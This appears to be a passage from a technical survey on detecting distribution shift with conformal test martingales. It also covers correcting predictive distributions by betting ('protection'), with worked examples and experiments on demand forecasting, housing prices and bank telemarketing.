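A weighted monitor tests both that the label still depends on the input as before and that the weights are right. Suppose the operator in the two-group example believes 70% of the target inputs equal 1, when the true share is 80%. Her weights are then 1.4 and 0.6, and her weighted reference density is 1 + 0.4(u − 0.5). An ideal bettor gains about 0.0017 nats per label from this error and raises an alarm after roughly 1,750 labels, although no concept shift has occurred.

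The same error affects prediction intervals. For a pure covariate shift, Ai and Ren prove that coverage falls short of its target by at most half the average absolute error of the normalised weights over the source. Here the average error is 0.2, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed to cover only 80%. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. If the operator uses the weighted source PITs to set an upper limit intended to cover 90% of outcomes, it covers 89.2%. Ai and Ren also show how to allow for a limited concept shift by raising the nominal coverage. If the distribution of the label given the input may have moved by up to 0.05 in total variation, meaning that no event's probability has changed by more than 5 percentage points, a nominal 95% interval guarantees 90% coverage when the weights are exact.

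Prinster and colleagues show that poorly estimated weights can cause an alarm, using a synthetic shift in which no straight boundary separates the shifted inputs from the source inputs. Logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries, estimated the weights poorly, so the intervals became too wide and the monitor raised an alarm. A small neural network estimated the weights well enough to avoid the alarm. The example doesn't measure how often poor weights cause alarms.

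Weighting also fails, less obviously, where the source has no data. Suppose 1,000 reference observations have a total weight of 1,000, and a patient much older than nearly all of them gets a weight of 200. His share of the total weight is then 200/1,200 ≈ 17%. As this share approaches 100%, the p-value approaches the random draw θ, which is uniform whatever the outcome. A plain weighted monitor would therefore detect nothing in the region where the model is least reliable. To prevent this, WATCH replaces θ with its most extreme value whenever the new observation's share is so large that the prediction interval covers every possible outcome. This deliberately makes the p-values non-uniform and pushes the monitor towards an alarm, so Ville's limit no longer applies to those rounds.

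### Confirming that the weights fit

If a weighted monitor raises no alarm, the weights may be right, or the monitor may lack data. Choi's procedure for confirming covariate balance instead requires evidence for the weights. The operator fixes the weights before monitoring starts and chooses some functions of the input whose averages should match, such as the mean age or the share of one group, with a tolerance for each. As unlabelled target inputs arrive, she computes a confidence sequence for each average, which is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. She confirms the weights once every interval lies within its tolerance of the weighted source average. If any true average is out of tolerance, the chance that she ever confirms the weights is at most δ.

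For m functions with values between 0 and 1, one valid interval after n inputs extends √(ln(2mπ²n²/(6δ))/(2n)) on either side of the observed average. In the two-group example, the weights 1.6 and 0.4 imply that input 1 makes up 80% of the inputs. Confirming that share to within 5 percentage points with δ = 0.05 takes at least 4,200 inputs, and confirming it to within 10 points takes about 890. Choi notes that other confidence sequences can be narrower.

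A finite source sample also makes the weighted source average uncertain, so the operator must narrow the permitted band. If that average lies between 77% and 83% and the tolerance is 5 points, the interval for the target must fit between 78% and 82%. If the source interval is more than twice as wide as the tolerance, the operator cannot confirm the weights with any number of target inputs. Very unequal weights make such a wide interval more likely. Choi recommends reporting the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 source observations, it is about 735 in the two-group example and only 200 in the example with three inputs.

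The procedure confirms the weights only for the chosen functions. Weights that balance the mean age, for example, may still leave too few very old patients. No check on the inputs can detect a concept shift. Choi also tracks the product of the weights of all target inputs so far, which is a test martingale if the inputs still follow the source. In the two-group example, this product reaches 20 after about 16 inputs with the correct weights and after about 18 with the wrong weights of 1.4 and 0.6. It therefore quickly shows that weighting is better than not weighting, but gives little evidence of whether the weights are accurate.

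An operator may also know in advance what range of input shifts she can handle. Choi's test for this case raises an alarm only if the inputs leave that range. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and any share of 1s between 30% and 70% is acceptable. A bettor can then multiply her capital by 8/7 after each 1 and by 2/3 after each 0. She expects no gain if the share is 70% and a loss if it is lower. If the share is 80%, her capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about 120 inputs, without any labels.

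### Comparing within groups

If the inputs fall into a few groups, the operator can avoid weights by ranking each PIT only among earlier PITs from the same group. Covariate shift between the groups changes how often each group appears but not the distribution of PITs within it, so these p-values stay uniform whatever the mix of groups.

The idea comes from *Testing for concept shift online*, where Vovk ranks each observation among those with the same label. He notes that any feature with finitely many values could replace the label. His test martingale is unaffected by changes in label frequencies, and a second martingale bets only on those changes. Vovk proves that their product is also a test martingale for exchangeable data if the two use independent random draws to break ties. The logarithm of the total evidence is therefore exactly the sum of the two martingales' logarithms.

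Vovk applied the method to 9,298 scanned handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, using the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour as the score. The martingale for changes in the digits' appearance ended near 10⁵⁵. Its product with the martingale for changes in how often each digit occurred ended above 10⁹³, so the second martingale contributed a factor of roughly 10³⁸. The product ended far above an ordinary conformal martingale with the same score and betting strategy. Vovk admits that he chose the jumping rate of 0.1 partly because it worked well on these data, but that choice can hardly account for evidence of this size.

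If groups of inputs replace the labels, the same product separates changes in the mix of groups from changes within them. Shifts within a group can still cause an alarm, and small groups provide little reference data. Density ratios are more practical when the inputs have many continuous variables.

### Monitoring the loss itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2021 to call a change harmful if it raises the average loss above a limit set by the operator. The operator also chooses the loss, such as 1 if a prediction interval misses the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 15%. A bettor can double her capital after every miss and multiply it by 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82 after every hit. On average, each bet leaves her capital unchanged if the miss rate is exactly 15% and shrinks it if misses are rarer. If the miss rate rises to 30%, her capital reaches 20 times its starting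 value after about 42 labels.

This monitor tracks only how a change affects the loss, whatever the cause. In the two-group example, outcomes exceed the model's 90th percentile 12.7% of the time after the shift. We would not expect the test to raise an alarm if the tolerated rate is 15%, and at 10% even an ideal bettor needs about 800 labels. The choice of loss also matters, because some losses can rise even if all stated probabilities are correct, as the log loss did when stormy days became more common. In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues extended the approach to cases where the labels never arrive and the operator has to estimate the losses.

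Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with this kind of monitor after artificial concept shifts, in which they altered the labels in a way that depended on some of the inputs. The table gives the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The weighted martingale and the risk test limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The weighted Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the risk change detector are designed to average at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

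| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Risk test | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted martingale detected the change more than three times as fast as the risk test. Ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast as weighted ones, so the weights did not cause the gain. It more likely arose because the martingales use the rank of every error, while the risk test only records whether an interval missed. The risk test also has to set aside extra data to estimate the source risk. Among the methods that allow occasional false alarms, the difference was smaller. On bike rentals, the risk change detector was as fast as Shiryaev–Roberts at detecting the change, but took 82 to 216 seconds to compute per run instead of less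 than one. Prinster and colleagues set the tolerated increase in risk to zero, so they did not test the case that suits risk monitoring best, where the operator can accept a small loss of coverage.

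## How does a winning bet become a corrected predictive distribution?

After an alarm shows that a model is wrong, the operator still needs a forecast for tomorrow. *Protected probabilistic classification* (2021) describes two gaps, one between a change and its detection and another between the detection and the arrival of a retrained model. In *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting*, Vovk (2021) proposed filling both gaps by letting the monitor's bets correct the forecasts from the first day. He soon renamed the procedure "protection". He developed it because industrial partners such as AstraZeneca and Stena Line kept finding that their data had changed by the time a trained model was ready for use.

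### From a bet to a density

Suppose the base model's next forecast has density f and distribution function F, and the bettor has chosen the betting function b for the next PIT. The protected prediction has the density

f\*(y) = b(F(y)) · f(y).

This is a proper density. It is never negative, and the substitution u = F(y), with du = f(y) dy, turns its integral into ∫₀¹ b(u) du = 1. Stopping the integral at y gives the distribution function

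F\*(y) = B(F(y)), where B(v) = ∫₀ᵛ b(u) du.

The factor b(F(y)) by which the capital grows is therefore f\*(y)/f(y), the ratio of the two densities at the actual outcome. Multiplying these ratios over n rounds and taking logarithms gives

ln Sₙ = (total log loss of the base model) − (total log loss of the protected model).

A capital of 20 means that the protected forecasts' total log loss so far is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats lower than the base model's, and a capital of 1/20 means that it is 3.0 nats higher. The equation holds for every sequence of outcomes, however they were generated. A test martingale is a likelihood ratio with the base model in the denominator. The test rejects the base model when the ratio is high, while protection uses the numerator as the new forecast.

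Suppose the grid operator's forecast of peak demand is normal with mean 30 GW and standard deviation 2 GW, and she bets b(u) = 0.5 + u because she expects higher demand. The protected forecast raises the chance of a peak above 33 GW from 6.7% to 9.8%. If the peak is exactly 33 GW, the PIT is 0.933 and her capital is multiplied by 1.433. The log loss falls from 2.74 to 2.38, a difference of ln 1.433 = 0.36. A peak of 27 GW would have raised the loss by 0.57.

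An older method, defensive forecasting, also starts from a test martingale, but it chooses forecasts against which the martingale cannot grow. This usually requires solving an equation in every round, whereas protection only requires multiplying two functions.

### The Simple Jumper as a forecaster

Any betting strategy can drive the correction. Vovk uses the Simple Jumper, whose three accounts always amount to one linear bet. Each round has four steps:

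1. Redistribute a fraction J of the money among the accounts C₋₁, C₀ and C₁.
2. Compute the slope ε = (C₁ − C₋₁)/C, where C is the total capital.
3. Issue the forecast F\* = B(F), with B(v) = v − (ε/2) · v(1 − v).
4. When the label arrives, compute the PIT under the base model and update the accounts as in the test.

The slope depends only on past rounds, so the operator can issue the corrected forecast before she sees the outcome. The PITs in step 4 come from the base model, not from the corrected forecast.

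To find the corrected median, set B(v) = 1/2. This gives the quadratic equation εv² + (2 − ε)v − 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is

v = (ε − 2 + √(ε² + 4))/(2ε).

The new median is the base model's v-quantile. In the earlier example, the slope was 0.43 after PITs of 0.9 and 0.8, which gives v = 0.553. The median of the third day's forecast therefore moves from 30 GW to about 30.3 GW, and the chance of a peak above 33 GW rises to 8.0%. The correction is small because two high PITs are weak evidence.

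Farran suggests a related correction for use after an alarm, which multiplies the predictive density by a power of the estimated PIT density, with the power closer to zero when the evidence is weak. He leaves this to future work. The Simple Jumper already does something similar, since its slope stays near zero until one account has clearly outgrown the others.

### A jump in the mean

Vovk's simulation has 1,000 outcomes from N(0, 1) followed by 1,000 from N(1, 1). The base model predicts N(0, 1) throughout, so it is correct only for the first 1,000. With J = 0.01, the Simple Jumper's capital had fallen to 0.0114 by the time of the change, then rose to 1.1 × 10⁹¹ by the end.

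Protection increased the total log loss by 4.5 nats over the first 1,000 outcomes. A Mean Jumper with four jumping rates could not have increased it by more than ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. Over the second 1,000 outcomes, protection reduced the loss by about 214 nats. A forecaster who knew the date and size of the change would expect to reduce it by 0.5 nats per outcome, or 500 in total, so protection achieved a little over 40% of that reduction.

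The shape of the bet was the main limit, so more data would not have helped much. The slope of the Simple Jumper cannot exceed 1, and at a slope of 1 the corrected median is the 0.618-quantile of N(0, 1), which is 0.30. The true median is 1. Vovk also tried accounts with slopes of −2, 0 and 2. A slope of 2 moves the median to 0.54, and no steeper slope is possible because the line would be negative at one end of the interval.

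The ideal bet is, as before, the density of the PITs. For a shift from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), the ratio of the true density to the model's gives

b(u) = exp(Φ⁻¹(u) − 1/2).

This function is 0.61 at u = 0.5, 2.2 at u = 0.9 and 6.2 at u = 0.99, and it grows without bound as u approaches 1, so no straight line can match it. Putting the function into the protection formula gives exp(y − 1/2) times the density of N(0, 1), which is exactly the density of N(1, 1).

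Vovk also compared the ideal bet with three simple powers of u. The table gives the corrected median and the expected reduction in log loss from always using the same bet after the change.

| Bet | Corrected median | Nats saved per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + u (slope 1) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2u (slope 2) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 3u² | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 4u³ | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| exp(Φ⁻¹(u) − 1/2) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

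The cubic bet gets the median almost exactly right but reduces the loss less than the quadratic bet does, because its protected forecast is too narrow. The bet 4u³ turns N(0, 1) into the distribution of the largest of four independent standard normal draws, which has a standard deviation of only 0.70. An operator who judged a correction by its point predictions alone would still choose the cubic bet. The quadratic bet was also the best of the three powers in Vovk's own run.

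Linear bets don't help when the spread is wrong. Vovk proposes a V-shaped bet for that case, equal to 1 − ε(u − 0.25) up to u = 0.5 and 1 + ε(u − 0.75) above it. With ε = 2, it leaves the operator's median at 30 GW and raises the chance of a peak above 33 GW from 6.7% to 9.6%. If the true standard deviation is 3 GW, the correct probability is 15.9%, so this bet also moves the forecast in the right direction but not far enough.

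### House prices in Boston

Vovk's only test on real data uses Boston Housing, a standard dataset of house prices by neighbourhood. The base model predicts a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from the six most similar neighbourhoods seen so far. Vovk protected its 500 predictions using a Simple Jumper with slopes up to 2 and J = 0.1, and the Jumper's capital ended at 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

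| Measure | Base model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the median | 3.445 | 2.884 |
| Root mean square error of the median | 5.334 | 4.492 |
| CRPS | 2.599 | 2.440 |

Vovk's table labels the second row "MSE", but the values must be root mean square errors. A mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is 11.9 for the base model.

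The huge final capital corresponds to a log-loss saving of 36 nats, or only 0.07 per prediction, which Vovk finds unimpressive. The absolute error fell by 16% and the CRPS by 6%. After sorting the individual errors, he found that protection tended to pull them towards zero, especially where the base model had predicted too high a price.

This is weak evidence for the use Vovk has in mind. The dataset is small and contains no known change between training and deployment. The base model also keeps learning from each new label, unlike a model that is fixed after training. Vovk used J = 0.01 in the simulation and 0.1 here, and if he chose the second value after looking at the results, the gain is overstated. The test does show that a crude base model can leave a pattern in its PITs that a simple betting strategy can exploit.

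### Right on average, wrong in each group

A correction that works only through F applies the same rule to every forecast. In the two-group example of covariate shift, when 80% of the inputs equal 1, a bettor who has learned the density of the PITs gets the same corrected distribution function, 0.7y + 0.3y², as the operator got by weighting the source PITs. The operator needed the density ratio to do this without target labels, whereas the bettor uses target labels and doesn't need the ratio.

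The corrected forecast is calibrated for all inputs together. Within the groups, the result is mixed:

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| True chance of an outcome above 0.9 | 14.5% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Base forecast | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected forecast | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Log loss saved, in nats | 0.036 | −0.066 | 0.015 |

Forecasts improve for the larger group and worsen for the smaller one. If input 0 stands for a hospital's few elderly patients, protection has made their forecasts worse while the overall PIT histogram became flat. Vovk notes that this happens because the Simple Jumper ignores the inputs, so it can improve calibration but not resolution.

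The remedy is to bet with a different function b(u | x) for each input, which makes the protected distribution function B(F(y | x) | x). Vovk suggests, for example, separate Simple Jumpers for men and women. Only one of them bets in each round, so the total capital is the product of their capitals, and their reductions in log loss add up. In the two-group example, the jumpers would move towards the slopes of 1 and −1 that gained 0.043 nats per label in the test, and the forecasts would approach the true densities.

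A correction that is right at every input also stays right when only the inputs change, so the operator can learn it from source data before any shift. She would have to relearn a pooled correction after every shift, because it is right only for the current mix of inputs. But she can use only a group's own labels to learn that group's correction. If input 0 has a 20% share, its jumper gets one label in five.

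Even an input-dependent bet cannot put probability where the base density is zero, because zero times any finite factor is zero. The galaxy model that assigned zero density to some redshifts would need a different base distribution.

### Corrections that vary smoothly with the input

Separate bettors are impractical when the inputs are continuous, because hardly any two days are alike. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) instead uses PITs from similar cases. To correct tomorrow's forecast, the method finds the k most similar inputs in a validation set, takes their PITs and reads off the matching quantiles of tomorrow's forecast. If three similar days had PITs of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.93, the matching quantiles of the operator's forecast are peaks of 28.3, 30.5 and 33.0 GW. With enough neighbours, these values form a sample from the corrected distribution. The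 method also handles several outcomes at once, because it keeps the PITs of each past case together and so preserves the dependence between the outcomes.

*Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* fits the whole family of curves G(p | x) in one regression. Since G(p | x) is the chance of a PIT of at most p at input x, the true distribution function is G(F(y | x) | x), which is Vovk's formula with G in place of B. A monotone neural network can estimate G without assuming a shape for the curves, but it needs many labels. Suppose the operator has 1,000 past outcomes, 50 of them from days like tomorrow. On average, only 0.5 of those 50 outcomes have a PIT in the lowest 1%, so she has almost no data for estimating that tail.

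*Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* therefore assumes that the PITs at each input follow a Kumaraswamy distribution, with

G(p | x) = 1 − (1 − pᵃ)ᵇ,

where a and b are positive and depend on x. For a = b = 1 the forecast stays as it was. All 50 nearby PITs now help to estimate the two parameters, and these determine the tail. In theory, this makes it possible to estimate far smaller tail probabilities from the same number of labels, but only if the assumed family has nearly the right tail. If it does not, an error remains however many labels arrive.

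The paper tests this on outcomes simulated from a skewed Gumbel distribution whose spread depends on the input. The base model is a normal distribution with fixed spread. For each calibration point, the method fits a and b to the 15 nearest neighbours and smooths the estimates with gradient boosting, a regression method built from many small decision trees. With 25 to 100 calibration points, it had lower error than the version without an assumed shape, and the advantage was greatest for the smallest samples and in the upper tail. This is encouraging for rare events, although simulated data with two inputs are an easy test.

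A correction can also focus on a range of outcomes. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) defines a conditional PIT for this purpose, computed from the forecast distribution restricted to that range. If only peaks above 33 GW matter, a peak of 34 GW has a conditional PIT of 0.66. Conditional PITs are uniform if the forecast is correct. They test the forecast of how far demand exceeds 33 GW when it does, so the operator must separately check the forecast of how often demand exceeds 33 GW.

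For operators who know the density ratio, *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) builds a set of predictive distributions from weighted source data and proves that the set contains a calibrated one. A second construction allows for uncertain weights. The operator does not learn which member is calibrated, so the result is most useful when the members are close together.

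### Corrections that change over time

If the errors themselves change over time, a correction must also discount old data. The most cautious approach, in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), recalibrates distribution functions online without assuming that the data follow any probability distribution. Wu and Griffin's approach is closer to Vovk's. Their corrected forecast is τ(F(y)), where τ is an increasing map from [0, 1] to itself, so τ is Vovk's B and its slope is a betting function. Without mentioning bets, they reach the same conclusions about the gain, including that the PITs' divergence from uniformity limits its expected value, so correcting an almost calibrated model can gain little.

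They compare two kinds of map. One is the distribution function of a beta distribution, with two parameters. The other is a spline, a curve made of several smooth pieces, which had 16 parameters in the simulations. They learn each map in three ways:

- **Refitting.** Every 50 periods, fit the map to all past PITs.
- **Score-driven updating.** After each outcome, move the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. Five versions, from one that never moves to one that moves fast, run side by side, and the weights favour those that have recently done well.
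- **Adding a network.** Before each outcome, a small neural network chooses a first map from the shape of the current forecast, such as its spread and skewness. A score-driven map then corrects what remains.

The base forecasts were linear pools, which are weighted averages of several models' predictive distributions. The table shows the average reduction in log loss per period, in nats, for six of the seven simulated settings.

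| Fault in the pool | Beta, refitted | Beta, score-driven | Beta, network | Spline, refitted | Spline, score-driven | Spline, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too wide | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.129 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.099 |
| Too narrow | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.013 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| Biased | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Misses two peaks | 0.001 | −0.010 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
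| Misses three peaks | 0.002 | −0.010 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| Spread switches | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.134 |

When the fault was constant, as in the second and third rows, refitting to all past data worked best, because the other methods kept reacting to noise. The beta map did not help with outcomes that had several peaks, which its two parameters cannot describe. In the last row, the pool was too narrow in some periods and too wide in others. These two faults largely cancelled in the PIT histogram, just as the errors of the two groups did, so refitting learned only a weak correction, while the score-driven maps could follow the switches.

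The network did best there because it did not have to wait for labels. When the pooled models began to disagree, the pool widened at once, and the network's saving jumped to about 0.2 nats in the first period. The other methods stayed near zero for at least 30 periods. The network works only if a change in the errors also changes the shape of the forecast, so it would miss the change if a model remained equally confident about unfamiliar inputs.

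The corrections helped less on real data. For monthly returns of nine currencies against the dollar, the pool was already close to calibrated, and no correction improved its log loss significantly. The refitted spline raised the log loss by about 0.04 nats per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. A second way of combining the same models gave intervals that were too wide. The adaptive beta maps reduced the log loss of that combination by up to 0.05 nats per month, and the improvement was significant for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

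For quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the pool tended to predict too high a rate and failed three of the four uniformity tests in all 12 of its settings. After correction, every method passed all four. Yet the changes in log loss ranged from a decrease of 0.032 nats per quarter to an increase of 0.045, and none was significant. The increase of 0.045 came from the refitted spline, which estimated 13 parameters from at most 150 PITs. The score-driven beta map did improve the 95% intervals. Their average score, which penalises both width and misses, fell by about 9%.

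Wu and Griffin did not include Vovk's Jumper in these comparisons, so we can't say how much worse its simple linear bets would have done than more flexible maps, or how much better in the short samples where the spline did badly.

Adaptive corrections can also introduce correlation over time into the PITs. In one simulation, the pool's PITs passed a test for such correlation in 7.1 of 12 settings on average, but in none after an adaptive beta correction. For inflation, the PITs failed this test both before and after every correction. Their histogram was flat, but a bettor who used the last few PITs to choose her next bet might still have made money against the corrected forecasts.

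## Does the method carry over to class probabilities?

Many models predict a class instead of a quantity. Suppose a bank's model gives a customer a 10% chance of opening a deposit account if the bank calls her. The label is 1 if she opens one and 0 if she doesn't. A binary label like this needs the randomised PIT, which draws a number uniformly between 0 and 0.9 for a label of 0, and between 0.9 and 1 for a label of 1. The position within each interval is pure chance, so betting on it only adds noise to the bettor's capital.

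The bettor should therefore use a betting function that is constant on each interval. Let p be the model's probability of a sale and p′ any other probability. The function that equals p′/p on the upper interval and (1 − p′)/(1 − p) on the lower one integrates to p′ + (1 − p′) = 1, and every betting function that is constant on each interval has this form. Betting against a yes/no forecast therefore means naming a different probability. If the model's probability is 0.1 and the bettor names 0.2, a sale doubles her capital and a refusal reduces it by 11%.

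To bet on every case, she needs a rule that turns any p into a p′. *Protected probabilistic classification*, by Vovk, Ivan Petej and Alex Gammerman, calls such a rule a calibrating function. The simplest family in the paper is p′ = p + θp(1 − p), with θ between −1 and 1. Averaging the linear bet 1 + ε(u − 0.5) over the random position within each interval gives this function with θ = ε/2. Like the linear bet, it can raise or lower all probabilities together, but it cannot correct a model that is overconfident in both directions.

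Uniform PITs are stronger evidence for a yes/no forecast than for a continuous one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* proves that the randomised PITs are uniform if and only if, for every p, a share p of the cases with forecast p are positive. If the model uses only a few different probabilities, and the true share of positives among the cases with forecast p is q, the PITs of these cases have density (1 − q)/(1 − p) below 1 − p and q/p above it. The pooled density therefore has a step at 1 − p unless q = p. Each forecast probability has its step at a different place, so errors at different probabilities cannot cancel.

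Errors can still cancel among customers with the same forecast, as in the two-group example, so a covariate shift can make the model miscalibrated.

### Cox's functions

For their main experiments, Vovk, Petej and Gammerman used a family that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958:

f(p) = p^β · e^α / (p^β · e^α + (1 − p)^β).

The function raises the model's odds, p/(1 − p), to the power β and multiplies them by e^α. A positive α makes the positive label more likely for every case. A β below 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a β above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With α = 0 and β = 1, the function leaves the forecast unchanged.

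A forecast of 10% has odds of 1/9. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, the odds become 1/3 and the probability becomes 25%. The table gives the new probability for all nine functions in the experiments.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −1 | 10.9% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| α = 0 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| α = 1 | 47.5% | 23.2% | 3.2% |

With more than two classes, the function raises each class's probability to the power β, multiplies it by a weight for that class, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

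### The Composite Jumper

No one knows in advance which function will work best, and the best one may change over time. The Composite Jumper therefore bets on all nine. It keeps half of its capital in a reserve that never bets, which limits how much protection can cost. The other half goes in equal parts to three Jumpers with jumping rates J of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Each Jumper has nine accounts, one per function, and starts with all its money in the account that leaves the forecast unchanged. Each case then has four steps:

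1. In each Jumper, take a fraction J out of every account and divide the money equally among the nine accounts.
2. Apply the nine functions to the base forecast p. Average the results, weighting each by its account's share of the total capital and counting the reserve as a vote for p. This average is the protected prediction p′.
3. When the label arrives, multiply each account by the probability that its function gave to that label, divided by the base model's probability for it.
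4. Add up the accounts and the reserve to get the new capital.

Suppose half of the capital now backs the unchanged forecast and half backs the function with α = 1 and β = 1. For a forecast of 10%, the protected prediction is the average of 10% and 23.2%, or 16.6%. If the customer buys, the second half grows by a factor of 2.32 and then makes up 70% of the capital. Ignoring redistribution, the next forecast of 10% becomes 19.2% after a sale and 16.1% after a refusal. The capital changes by the factor p′/p after a sale and (1 − p′)/(1 − p) after a refusal, so its logarithm is again the total saving in log loss.

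### Selling deposits by telephone

The main test used Bank Marketing, a dataset of 45,211 sales calls by a Portuguese bank from 2008 to 2013, listed in chronological order. Vovk, Petej and Gammerman trained a random forest on the first 10,000 calls and tested it on the other 35,211. The forest often gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log loss infinite if the prediction is wrong, so they cut off probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99.

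*Protected probabilistic classification* measures how well the forecasts rank customers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen buyer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-buyer. Protection with the nine Cox functions raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.898. Protection with only three functions from the simpler family (θ = −1, 0 or 1) raised it to 0.832.

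With the Cox functions, the total log loss in decimal logarithms fell from 7185.1 to 3953.4, or from 0.47 to 0.26 nats per call. Predicting a 14% chance for every call, the actual share of sales in the test data, would have given a loss of 0.40 nats per call, so the unprotected forest did worse than this constant prediction and the protected one did clearly better. Protection also raised the AUC of six other learning algorithms by between 0.16 and 0.25.

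### Better rankings from increasing functions

All nine functions are increasing, and so is any weighted average of them. Protection therefore cannot change which of two customers ranks higher if the bank scores them at the same moment. The AUC rose because it also compares calls made at different times, and the correction changes over time.

Suppose 5% of calls succeed in the first half of a period and 40% in the second. A model that gives every call the same probability has an AUC of 0.5. A forecaster who gives 5% to all early calls and 40% to all late ones reaches 0.75 without knowing anything about the customers.

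Similarly, in the bank data, only 3.5% of the training calls succeeded, compared with 14.0% of the test calls, and the success rate rose sharply towards the end. When Vovk, Petej and Gammerman shuffled the customers' data among the test calls, which made the inputs useless, the forest's AUC was 0.501. Protection still raised it to 0.773, so a large part of the improvement came from tracking the changing success rate. That part could help the bank decide whether calling is worthwhile this month, but not which of today's customers to call first.

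The rise in sales also means that these data are not a clean test of covariate shift. Covariate shift can raise the share of positive labels, as it did in the clinic example, but a correct model's probabilities would rise with it. The forest's probabilities did not rise enough, and the capital grew fastest when the success rate rose. The experiment doesn't show whether the forest was wrong for the new customers or similar customers had become more willing to buy.

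Protection depends on labels, and in the main experiment it received one after every call. With only every hundredth label, the AUC was still 0.86. The share of labels mattered more on a second dataset, where the task is to predict whether the electricity price in New South Wales will go up or down. Protection raised the AUC there from 0.792 to 0.914 with all labels, to 0.842 with every tenth and only to 0.795 with every hundredth. The forest made fewer errors without protection when it received the labels of preceding periods as inputs, so a better base model could have achieved some of this gain.

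The method also worked with three classes. The task was to identify a university building from the strength of its wireless signals, and one of the three buildings never appeared in the test data. Protection reduced a random forest's errors from 556 to 208 in 9,937 cases. It did not reduce the 1,185 errors of a decision tree, which had given probability 1 to the wrong building each time.

### Recalibration without a shift

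*Protected Probabilistic Classification Library* (Petej, 2025) presents a Python package for the method and tests it more widely. The example on PyPI's *Protected Classification package* page assumes that cases arrive one after another and passes the true test labels to the program along with the inputs. A protected classifier therefore learns from test labels that a classifier recalibrated once before deployment does not use.

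Petej first used synthetic datasets with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, five datasets for each number of classes, and tested five types of classifier. Each dataset had 2,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. He changed the last 500 test cases in one of three ways, then shuffled all 1,000. The table gives the average expected calibration error, computed over all classes. Venn-ABERS recalibrates a classifier on source data.

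| Change in half of the test cases | Uncalibrated | Uncalibrated, protected | Venn-ABERS | Venn-ABERS, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Only inputs with one feature below zero | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| One class left out | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.187 | 0.139 |

When Petej created a shift by restricting the inputs, protection reduced the error of uncalibrated classifiers by 0.032. It reduced the error by 0.022 without any shift, so about two-thirds of the gain could come from ordinary recalibration. Venn-ABERS did almost as well without any test labels, with an error of 0.060 against 0.056 for protection.

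The whole increase in the uncalibrated classifiers' average error under the shift came from the datasets with three classes, where restricting the inputs raised the error from 0.051 to 0.180. For 2, 5 and 10 classes, the average error barely changed, from 0.058 to 0.057. Protection reduced the three-class error to 0.122. This reduction of 0.058 is about three times the reduction on three-class data without a shift, so protection did counter some of the damage. However, it removed less than half of the added error, and the result rests on five synthetic datasets.

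Shuffling also made the test less relevant to monitoring. It spread the changed cases evenly over the stream, so the test data differed from the training data but their distribution stayed the same throughout the test. The Jumpers only had to learn one fixed correction, so their ability to switch between functions was of little use.

The nine functions can only partly correct the forecasts in the experiment with swapped labels. In a two-class problem, swapping half of the labels and shuffling the cases makes both labels about equally likely for every input, so the right forecast is close to 0.5. Cox's function with β = 0 would turn every forecast into 0.5, but the smallest β in the package is 0.5, which only lowers a forecast of 99% to 91%. On the two-class datasets, the average error of the uncalibrated classifiers therefore fell only from 0.42 to 0.32.

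Petej also repeated the Bank Marketing experiment with a larger forest. The log loss fell from 0.589 to 0.363, but accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 87.1%. Always predicting "no sale" would have been right in 86.0% of cases.

### Rotated digits

Rotating an image of a handwritten digit does not change its label as long as the digit remains readable, so moderate rotations are close to pure covariate shift. Petej trained a neural network on upright digits and rotated half of the 10,000 test images by a fixed angle. The table gives averages over five runs.

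| Rotation | Calibration error | Protected | Log loss | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0198 | 0.0144 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| 30° | 0.0240 | 0.0175 | 0.277 | 0.278 |
| 50° | 0.0499 | 0.0377 | 0.691 | 0.655 |
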